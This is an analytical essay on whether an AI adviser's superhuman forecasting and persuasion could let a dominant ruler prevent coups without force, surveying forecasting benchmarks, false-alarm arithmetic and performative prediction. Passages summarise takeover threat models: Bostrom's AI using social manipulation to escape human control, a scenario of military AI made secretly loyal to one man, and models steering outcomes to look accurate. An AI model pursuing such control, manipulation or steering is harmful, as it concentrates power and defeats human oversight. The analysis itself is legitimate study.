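# Whether superhuman foresight can preempt or defuse rivals' turn to force

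## The claim and the five premises it rests on

Writers on advanced AI disagree about how much power a machine could give its owner through prediction and persuasion alone. A person, company or state that rises to dominance peacefully still faces people who may try to end that dominance by force. Part of the dispute is whether an AI system that could predict those people's actions and persuade them far better than any human could would let its owner prevent every coup, uprising or war without soldiers.

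Suppose a civilian president governs a country where the army obeys its own general staff. She controls the budget and has the support of the courts and most of the press, but she commands no troops. Her AI system predicts that in six weeks three generals will launch a *coup*, an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to seize executive power. The generals may well describe it as a response to a *self-coup*, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes more power.

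The AI system in this case is an *adviser*, meaning it answers questions and recommends actions but does not act on the world itself. The president is its *client*. The generals are her *rivals*. A rival is anyone who might use force to stop or displace a client, including the client's own officers. Their *turn to force* is the decision to use violence, or the threat of it, to pursue what they had pursued by other means.

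She can try to *preempt* the generals by acting before they do, so that the attempt cannot begin or cannot succeed. For example, she might get the defence ministry to post the tank commander abroad in the second week. She can try to *defuse* the plot by changing what the generals want or expect, so that they no longer prefer force. If they fear a purge, a guarantee of their posts and pensions might be enough. Or she can *deter* them with a believable prospect of failure or punishment, perhaps by letting each one learn that the garrison in the capital will not follow him. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, makes nearly the same distinctions among the ways societies deal with bad actors: locks prevent a break-in, penalties deter it, and upbringing leaves people with less wish to attempt it. In practice the categories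 overlap, since posting the tank commander abroad also shows the other two generals that she knows about the plot, which may deter them.

### Bare and conditional forecasts

*Foresight* here includes knowing both what a rival is likely to do and what the rival would do under each response open to the client. "Three generals will move in six weeks" is a bare forecast, which gives the president reason to worry but doesn't help her decide what to do. "They will not move if she offers them X" is a conditional forecast.

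Some invented numbers show how little of the second a client can recover from the first. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a coup at 80% if she does nothing, 90% if she tries to dismiss the generals, and 30% if she guarantees their posts. Suppose it also expects that she will do nothing with probability 0.6 and take each of the other two courses with probability 0.2. The bare forecast is the average over what she might do:

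0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.72

A president who hears only "72%" may well order the dismissals, which is the worst thing she could do. The number is also out of date as soon as she hears it, because the adviser calculated it by averaging over what she might do without knowing about the plot.

The conditional forecast also has to be causal. The president needs to know what her offer would do, which may differ from what usually happens to presidents who make such offers. This is hard to learn from past cases, because governments that raise officers' pay may be the ones that already fear a coup. Coups could then be more common after pay rises even if every rise made a coup less likely.

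Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), finds the same difficulty in conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome given that some action occurs. He thinks no wording of the bet can express the causal claim people usually intend. He proposes asking an AI forecaster for the causal answer directly, but concedes that nobody has an ironclad way to grade it.

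That concession is serious for the president because she will make one offer or none, and no one will see what the alternatives would have led to. An adviser can build a long public track record on unconditional questions, such as who will win an election. But she would still be extrapolating from that record if she trusted its forecast of how three particular men would respond to a promise of immunity. Testing the adviser's conditional forecasts on thousands of ordinary negotiations, where clients can vary the offer and see what follows, would help somewhat, but no one knows how far skill at salary disputes carries over to coups.

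### The argument

Suppose that the client is dominant or on the way to it, and that some rival would otherwise turn to force. The argument then runs:

1. The adviser foresees the turn to force early enough, and in enough detail, for the client to act.
2. Some non-violent act open to the client would change the rival's decision or keep the attempt from succeeding.
3. That act reaches the person who decides, and that person believes it.
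4. The settlement that follows holds.
5. None of this depends on *coercive backing*, meaning force that the client holds, or can call on from others, if persuasion fails.

If all five premises are true of each serious threat, the client's dominance can last without force. The conclusion doesn't follow from any four of them alone.

If the first premise is false, the president may still survive, but not because of her adviser. She could keep every officer content all the time and hope that this includes the dangerous ones. The detail of a warning matters as much as its lead time. She needs to know whom to talk to and have time to talk to them, so a warning that "parts of the army are restless" is too vague, and a precise one at midnight is too late.

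The second premise fails if the generals would rather fight than accept anything she can offer them, and she has no peaceful way to obstruct them. Even if her forecast is right to the hour, it can then help her leave the palace but not stay in power.

Even a good offer works only if the general who decides both hears it and believes it. He may refuse the client's calls. Or he may hear the offer and suspect a trap, especially if he knows that a very persuasive machine helped write it.

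Next, suppose the generals accept in March. By September the president is stronger, they are weaker, and she would gain by breaking her promise. If they foresee this, they may refuse in March. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Without the fourth premise, the president gains only some months, which is not enough to support a conclusion about lasting dominance.

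The first four premises imply that the violence does not happen, but the fifth is needed to show that force played no part in preventing it. If the generals stay in barracks because a loyal brigade surrounds the palace, or because a neighbouring state has promised to step in, the adviser may have helped a great deal, but the president still had force available. Pimpale makes a similar point in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly a lead large enough to let one actor dictate the future. Pimpale holds that gaining such an advantage need not involve a war, though in practice it usually depends on the possibility of war. His example is an international treaty that pools AI development in one project and punishes countries that defect. The treaty involves no fighting, but it still relies heavily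 on those punishments.

The conclusion also covers a series of threats, so it requires much more than a claim about one plot. If each of the first four premises holds with probability 0.9 for a given threat, independently of the others, all four hold about 66% of the time for one threat and about 1.5% of the time for ten in a row. At 0.99 each, the figure for ten threats is about 67%. These figures understate the president's safety in one respect, since plotters can bungle a coup without any help from the president's foresight, and real failures would not be independent. But an adviser can be far better than any human and still leave the president exposed over a decade. The weaker claim that such an adviser would make violent challenges rarer requires much less than all five premises.

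### Bostrom, and Davidson and his co-authors

The idea that strategy and persuasion might be routes to control owes much to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its sixth chapter describes six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking to take over the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, an AI would use strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to win support, steer what others do and escape human control. Those two correspond fairly well to the first three premises, since an adviser good enough at both would foresee the generals' turn to force, find an offer that would dissuade them, and phrase it so that they believed it.

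Bostrom does not supply the fifth premise, though. His AI seeks control for itself and can use all six powers, and one listed use of technology research is creating military force. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his central argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, refers to "cognitive and physical means" in the relevant premise. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggests that social manipulation alone might be enough for an AI's takeoff, because the AI could use it to get human researchers to help. Even in that scenario, persuasion is a way to acquire the other powers, whereas the adviser's client has to rely on persuasion and foresight throughout.

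In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar list strategic planning and persuasion, alongside weapons development and cyber offence, among the AI abilities that could help a small group seize a state. They expect exclusive access to such AI to strengthen even conventional power grabs by improving political strategy, propaganda and the search for legal weak points in a constitution. Davidson adds in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that self-coups tend to be long contests of manoeuvre between a leader and the institutions that check the leader. A leader who has powerful AI and can deny it to opponents would have a large advantage in that contest.

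They worry mostly about AI that helps someone carry out a coup, but the same abilities would help the president stop one. They also write that if everyone had these capabilities, rivals could keep each other in check. Bostrom's superpowers are also relative to what other agents can do. So the argument assumes an adviser that the generals cannot match. They can match ordinary AI forecasting now. Alexander paid $8 for a researched forecast and had it in five minutes, and a general could do the same.

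Davidson and his co-authors stress routes to power that rely on armies of machines, which need no persuading, so their case doesn't rest on talk either. In one of their scenarios, the head of a government AI project asks his AI adviser for a plan, and the plan is to make future military systems secretly loyal to him. The scenario ends with combat robots around the White House, so he has a great deal of coercive backing as well as excellent advice.

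### The doubters

Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence adds little to long-range strategy. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, and in a world of many interacting and unpredictable people they eventually become no better than a simple rule of thumb, at which point extra skill no longer helps. They compare this to weather forecasting, where heavy computation helps over days to weeks and then loses its advantage. They also cite Swedish army test scores, on which members of parliament score about 0.7 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2. If raw information processing were the key to leading a country, they would expect leaders to come from the very top of the range.

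The test scores are weak evidence about an adviser far outside the human range, since they show only whom voters and parties choose from among humans. The argument from horizons is stronger, but it doesn't weaken all the premises equally. Six weeks is a short horizon in politics, and the essay doesn't rule out a large advantage there. The argument does weaken the fourth premise, because whether a settlement will hold for ten years is the sort of question on which, according to the essay, the best forecaster does no better than a decent rule of thumb.

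Barak and Edelman also distinguish an "AI advisor", which explains how each decision would improve something its human user can measure, from an "AI CEO", whose long-term strategy people would have to follow on trust. They find it plausible that an AI advisor would help with high-level decisions, but see little or no evidence for an AI CEO. The president's adviser could be either. She can examine advice like "Guarantee their pensions, because they fear a purge." But if the adviser recommends something that looks mad and pays off only after eleven further moves, she has to obey blindly or ignore it. Barak and Edelman say little about social manipulation, except that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can count for.

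Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and question whether the adviser could exist. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), as summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), treats AI as a technology comparable to electricity and rejects both utopian and dystopian pictures of it as something like a separate species. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly those working in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that much of what happens in these areas is chance, which they call irreducible error, and that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone could know. Prospect magazine reports that they count political revolutions among the rare and surprising events that AI is likely to remain bad at predicting. If they are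 right, the first premise fails for the events that the president most needs to foresee.

Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but says he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats it as a test. With AI and the best human forecasters close to level in mid-2026, a plateau would support their view and continued improvement would be evidence against it. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, puts 60% on AI meaningfully outperforming most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, and presents this as a bet against their prediction. Both predictions could be true, however, because Khoja compares AI with humans working without AI assistance, while Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind teams with tools. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most things but not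 at forecasting. On that view, a failure to beat human forecasters would be little evidence about the adviser's other abilities, but the first premise would still be false.

The prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A general who gives up a coup that would probably have failed, in return for a secure post, is serving his own interest. The adviser only has to find the offer and make it credible. Narayanan and Kapoor's limit would apply to a general with good reason to think the coup would succeed and leave him better off than any offer the president can make.

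## How well coups and wars can be forecast

Nobody has tested whether an AI system can do what the first premise requires and foresee a plot like the generals' in time for the president to act. There is a lot of evidence on AI forecasting in general, and it shows that the best systems have roughly caught up with the best people. Research on forecasting political violence is more limited and less encouraging.

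### Level with the best human forecasters

The usual human yardstick is the *superforecaster*, a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often score both people and machines with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question this is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a coup at 80%. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the coup happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

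*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from the summer of 2024 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. Superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better), the median of a public sample scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best language models, scored 0.122. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, later adjusted the scores for question difficulty. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017, about a year's worth of AI progress. By extrapolation, it estimates that the models will match superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

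AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that there is no difference, and the Institute says they fit parity better than AI superiority.

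The result covers two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come from templates applied to data series such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. This is unsurprising, since machines are well suited to looking up a series and working out a base rate. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgment about a one-off event, so they are closer to what the president needs. In July Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on these too, the first time the Institute had seen a named system do so.

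Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that teams of superforecasters do better. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the Institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

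A more worrying point for the president in the same critique is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast decisions on American interest rates about as well as the market did, but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Copying a good price is sensible for interest rates, but no market trades on whether three particular generals are plotting, so an adviser that owes part of its score to other people's prices would do worse on the question she cares about.

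Live contests avoid the stale baseline. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran one from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. Its head-to-head score is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the humans do better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Bots had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals, scored individually, beat every bot.

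The bots came slightly closer to the professionals in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, puts the gap at −0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot this time. The change since spring is also well within the noise, so it can't show whether the bots are about to pass the professionals or have levelled off at about the same score.

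AI systems have beaten human forecasters in one contest, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to both. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer edition. A bot won it on 5 September, and according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems took second and fifth. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, compares recent tournament placings to exhibition results.

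On this evidence, AI forecasters are roughly level with excellent human forecasters, but the argument assumes an adviser far better than that. The president could already have hired excellent humans, and governments that employ good analysts still get surprised by coups. At this level, AI mostly adds speed and volume. Telling the Future says an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week, so an AI adviser could reassess every garrison in the country daily, which no team of analysts would attempt.

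Greater skill would also give earlier warning. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If the adviser had a similar edge over superforecasters, the president might hear of some dangers many months sooner. Nobody knows whether such an edge is possible, or whether it would extend to secret plots.

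### When the question is a war

Conflict researchers were building forecasting systems long before language models. Scandinavian researchers run one of the best known, the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, by country and by small grid square, up to three years ahead. Its organisers have also held prediction challenges for outside teams. In the first, teams predicted changes in the level of violence. In the second, in 2023–24, they predicted a probability distribution over the number of deaths, because a single best guess doesn't show the small chance of a catastrophic escalation. These forecasts help an aid agency decide where to put food and tents, but they don't identify who will decide to fight or what might change that person's mind.

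Conflict forecasts get much of their accuracy from persistence, since a country at war this month will probably be at war next month. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, concentrates on outbreaks in countries that have long been at peace. These countries lack the best predictor, recent violence, and such outbreaks are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from. Mueller and Rauh get some signal from the changing mix of topics in millions of newspaper articles, but they still regard these cases as much harder to forecast than the rest.

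Statistical models of coup risk have a similar weakness. They rely on facts such as poverty, regime type and whether the country has had a recent coup. These facts distinguish high-risk countries from low-risk ones fairly well, but they barely change from month to month, so the models are little help in predicting when a coup will be attempted.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, forecast escalations in violence less well than a simple statistical model, although being able to read about everything might have given them an advantage. The test covered 22 countries and asked whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level, which happened in 132 of 660 cases. Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which is high only when a forecaster catches most of the real escalations and raises few false alarms. The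 statistical model, a logistic regression that used eleven features of recent violence but not the country's identity, scored 0.402. Llama scored 0.374, and GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as answering "yes" every time.

The two models failed in opposite ways. Nemkova grouped countries by the number of English-language articles per violent event, a ratio more than 200 times higher for Israel than for Myanmar. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries in active conflict, including Myanmar, Somalia and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, so it missed all five real escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting. Giving them a three-month trend in the number of violent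 events made their overall scores worse, and GPT-4o's fell to 0.168.

The test was hard for the language models and not entirely fair. In the main run they were given a country's name and a date, while the regression was given recent death counts. Neither run gave them access to the news, which any serious forecasting system of 2026 uses. The results therefore reflect what two ageing models learned in training more than what a good adviser could do. The regression did better than the models, but in the least-covered group its alarms were barely more informative than knowing how violent those countries usually are. Deaths jumped in 53 of that group's 210 cases (25%), and the regression's alarms were right 29% of the time.

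In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested newer models on the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran in early 2026. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, wrote 42 checkable questions, and gave the models only articles already published at each moment. The war began after the models' training ended, so none of them could have memorised the outcome.

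On the day before the first strikes, most models judged that the crisis had moved past ordinary signalling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the American president could not withdraw a military build-up of that size without losing credibility. But when Li and colleagues asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and leaned towards predicting a deal, while Claude gave diplomacy a much lower chance. Across the whole period, the models did best on economics and logistics and worst on ambiguous political questions involving many actors.

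That is better than Nemkova's models did, though it is hard to know by how much. Li and colleagues studied a crisis that did become a war and included no crises that looked just as bad but ended without one, so no one can tell from their study how often the same models would have wrongly predicted war. They also don't present it as a benchmark. And the models had plenty of information, because a large military deployment makes the news for weeks, whereas generals planning a coup will try to keep their preparations out of the news.

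### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms matter so much because coups are rare. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a coup attempt occurs in 0.17% of country-months, a country-month being one country observed for one month. Suppose also that a warning system catches 90% of the months with an attempt and wrongly flags only 1% of the quiet ones. That sounds like an excellent system. Over 100,000 country-months:

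- 170 contain an attempt, and the system flags 153 of them.
- 99,830 are quiet, and the system flags about 998 of them.

It raises about 1,151 alarms, of which 153 are real, so it is right about 13% of the time. The answer depends heavily on how coup-prone the country is:

| Chance of an attempt in a given month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.02% (long stable) | about 2% |
| 0.17% (average) | about 13% |
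| 2% (very unstable) | about 65% |

As in Mueller and Rauh's hard case, a system that would be useful to a president in a country with frequent coups would be nearly useless in one that had been quiet for decades. For 90% of alarms to be real in the average country, the system could raise a false alarm in only about one quiet month in 5,900.

False alarms become a bigger problem when she asks who is plotting. Suppose 200 officers are senior enough to lead a coup and the adviser has the same error rates for individuals. In a month with no plot, it would still flag two of them on average.

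An alarm that is right 13% of the time is still worth having, because it means the danger is nearly 80 times its usual level, which would justify a closer look. But if a leader dismissed the officers it points to, in 87% of cases she would be punishing people who had planned nothing. She would lose competent commanders, and the rest of the army would learn that loyalty does not protect them. Suppose that dismissals halve the chance that a real plot goes ahead. If she ignores the alarm, she faces a 13.3% chance of a coup. If she acts on it, the real plots contribute about 6.6 percentage points, and the false alarms add the risk of new plots provoked by her dismissals. Acting on the alarm makes her less safe than ignoring it if a purge of loyal officers has more than about an 8% chance of provoking a coup.

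A second check would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. With the same error rates, about 93% of the alarms that passed both checks would be real, though the two together would catch only 81% of attempts. But a second AI system that reads the same newspapers and army reports is not independent, because whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second. She would need evidence from a different kind of source, such as an informant.

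Average scores also barely reflect skill at forecasting rare events. In this example, a forecaster who says "0%" every month earns an average Brier score of 0.0017 on coups. The warning system above earns about 0.0015 if it gives the correct probability both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. Catching nine coups in ten therefore improves the score by about 0.0002, which is too little to show up on a leaderboard of general questions. An adviser's rank on ForecastBench, even at the top, would not show whether it is good or poor at forecasting coups.

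### Forecasting what an offer would do

The forecasts discussed so far are unconditional, but the president needs conditional ones, and there is much less evidence about those. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported, after conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person. A proper benchmark was still some months away.

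The same piece describes a way to get from conditional forecasts to causal ones. A forecaster lists the background facts that might affect both the president's action and the outcome, such as the state of the economy or the army's mood, and gives a forecast for every combination. Ten yes-or-no facts make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of a person, but an AI system needs only some computing time to work through them. The forecaster then compares forecasts that differ only in what the president does. If coups are still less likely when she raises officers' pay, with the background facts held fixed, that is evidence that the pay rise itself helps.

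At least one company tries something like this, though no one has published a study of how well it works. The method controls only for facts that someone thought to list. If a general's decision depends on a private grudge, holding the economy fixed won't show how he would respond to an offer.

The Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations, to test whether AI systems can make causal forecasts at all. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, as often as they need, which they can't do with real history. These experiments may show whether a system can distinguish what an action causes from what usually follows it, but they can't show whether the system understands a particular general.

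No test yet measures the accuracy of conditional forecasts about a named leader's choice, such as whether a particular general would accept an ambassadorship if the president offered it in March. Researchers could score these forecasts when a government does make the offer, which would expose an adviser that was badly wrong, but they couldn't check forecasts about offers the government never made.

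### Which limits more intelligence could remove

Some of the failures above look fixable because they come from data no one has read or from poorly trained models. Nemkova notes that the news index in her study largely leaves out reporting in languages such as Hausa and Burmese. A stronger system could read that reporting, and one commercial forecasting agent has already worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a tournament question.

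Training on relevant data also helps. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked models to sort reports of violent events into six types. This is classification, not forecasting, but a model that misreads past events will struggle to forecast new ones. A small Llama model got 69% right in Cameroon and 79% in Nigeria. They then trained a Llama-based model on about 81,000 African conflict events, and it got 96% and 97%, nearly closing the gap between the two countries. The trained models still treated violence by state forces differently from similar violence by other groups. This distortion is a concern for a president whose adviser reads the army's own reports, because state forces are the people she needs to understand.

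Greater intelligence may not overcome other limits. One of the three generals may not have made up his mind. Even if the adviser knows his debts, his friends and everything he has said in public, the correct forecast might still be 60%. A forecaster who correctly says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and more thought won't improve it. The outcome may also depend on accidents, such as which colonel is on leave that weekend or whether a driver overhears a phone call.

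One of the main disputes is how much of politics is like this. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that much of it is when they make their prediction about forecasting. The Mellers result gives some reason to doubt that, since better forecasters could predict part of what looked like chance to ordinary ones. But there must be some limit to what can be predicted, and contests that end in a near-tie between bots and professionals don't show where it is.

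Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because the adviser has no access to a plan that three men discuss only in person. A more capable system could infer more from faint traces, such as a cancelled holiday or an odd request for fuel. But most cancelled holidays have innocent explanations, so relying on such traces would again produce false alarms, even if the plotters didn't try to mislead anyone. An informant would help more than a better model, but the president can recruit one only through a security service that answers to her, and some of the plotters may work there.

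These obstacles shrink as the coup approaches, but she also has less time to respond. Six months ahead, there may be no plan to discover, and the adviser can offer at most a sound estimate that the army is unusually dangerous this year. Six hours ahead, there are orders, moving vehicles and frightened junior officers, and a system that reads everything might name the garrison. For the premise to hold, the adviser must supply names and motives while there is still time to negotiate, perhaps several weeks ahead. At that point, a good forecast depends less on how clever the adviser is than on how much the plotters have already decided and how many people they have told.

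## Predicting opponents who know they are being predicted

Plotters can choose how much to decide in advance and how many people to tell, and generals who know that the president has an excellent adviser will make these choices with that in mind. They are harder to forecast than the weather because they can change their plans in response to the forecast. A general who learns that the adviser expects a coup on Friday, for example, can move on Thursday.

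The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023). He and the mathematician John von Neumann later analysed a similar problem from a Sherlock Holmes story, retold in Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*. Holmes leaves London on a train that stops at Canterbury on its way to Dover, and his enemy Moriarty chases him on a hired train. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on, and so on without end.

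Von Neumann and Morgenstern ended the regress by having both men choose at random. They assumed Holmes would rather escape abroad from Dover than just dodge Moriarty at Canterbury. In their solution, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, and Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. Moriarty catches Holmes if they pick the same station, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Neither man can do better on average by changing his own odds, even if he knows the other's.

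*Matching pennies* is a simpler game of the same kind. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A matcher who can read intentions perfectly wins every round against an opponent who chooses deliberately. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, there is no intention to read, so the matcher wins only half the rounds. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the matcher can always choose heads and win 70% of the rounds. The coin helps the opponent only if it lands after the matcher has committed or where the matcher can't see it.

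### How much a plotter can leave to chance

Holmes could easily randomise because he was already on the train and could get off at either station. The generals have to arrange fuel, crews and accomplices beforehand. If they tossed a coin to choose between Tuesday and Friday, they would have to be ready on both nights, and the toss would not hide the fuel. The president doesn't need to know which night they will choose if posting the tank commander abroad a week earlier would stop an attempt on either one.

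Randomising therefore hides a choice among prepared options, such as the date or route of an attack, much better than it hides the preparations. It helps more when the preparations look ordinary. A state that always keeps an army on the border can leave the date of an invasion to chance without having to move troops there first.

The generals could also toss a coin to decide whether to attack at all. But a general who thinks a coup is clearly worth the risk would then forgo it half the time. Tossing a coin makes sense for him only if he is roughly indifferent between attacking and not attacking, or if being unpredictable improves his odds of success enough to make up for the lost attempts. Most plotters probably have a strong preference one way or the other, which gives the adviser a basis for predicting what they will do.

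### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) responded to Morgenstern's pessimism about public forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which examined when a public forecast could come true despite people's reactions to it. Herbert Simon studied the same question for elections, where a poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three showed that some forecast can always match the outcome it causes, provided the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps.

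Suppose that the president publishes her adviser's estimate of the risk, and that a high figure discourages the generals because it suggests that she is on guard. If she publishes p, the chance of an attack becomes:

0.8 − 0.6p

A published forecast of 0.8 would be *self-defeating*, meaning that it would make itself false, because the chance would fall to 0.32. A forecast of 0.32 would also be self-defeating, because the chance would rise to about 0.61. But a forecast of 0.5 would be *self-consistent*, because the chance would then be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

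Now suppose there is one general, who attacks exactly when the published probability of an attack is below 0.5. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 0.5 guarantees an attack, making the correct probability 1, and any forecast of 0.5 or more guarantees that he stays in barracks, making it 0.

One man's decision to attack looks more like this jump than like the smooth line. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics of the 1954 result, such as Henshel, think continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the result rarely applies. But the adviser's uncertainty about the general can smooth the jump. If the adviser knows only that the general's threshold is between 0.3 and 0.7, with all values equally likely, then 0.5 is self-consistent again. In this example, learning more about the general narrows the range but doesn't improve the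 forecast the adviser can publish. The self-consistent forecast stays at 0.5 until the adviser knows the threshold exactly, and then there is none.

J. S. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. This is a problem for an adviser whose main strength is using a wide range of data, though a result about markets may not apply to plots.

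### Accuracy and steering

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from using the first. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when every model is tested on the data that would result from using that model.

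Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the error measure is well behaved. The smooth coup example works in a similar way. A forecaster who starts at 0.8 and keeps publishing the last observed rate will next publish 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54, with each error 60% the size of the one before. But this takes many rounds with rivals who keep reacting in the same way. The president may face these generals only once, so her adviser would have to know beforehand how they would react.

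*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who randomises can stay *calibrated* however abruptly people react to the forecasts. Calibration means roughly that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Against the general with a threshold of 0.5, the adviser could publish 0.49 half the time and 0.50 the other half. Attacks would follow half of the forecasts, so forecasts and outcomes would agree on average. The adviser would pass any test that treats nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same, but the president would still face an attack half the time.

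Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, the event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches between 50% and slightly more is calibrated in this sense but has a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst score any fixed forecast could get here. A forecaster who always says 0% or always says 100% scores 0.01, because announcing those forecasts moves the chance to 1% or 99%, respectively.

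When forecasting a coup, an adviser trained only for accuracy would have no incentive to prefer the forecast that keeps the peace. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use *learning* for improving a model by fitting current conditions, and *steering* for improving it by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to train a model without rewarding steering. The model looks for a more accurate forecast while holding the outcome of its last forecast fixed, then repeats the process. It still ends at a self-consistent forecast, but which one depends on accidents such as where it started.

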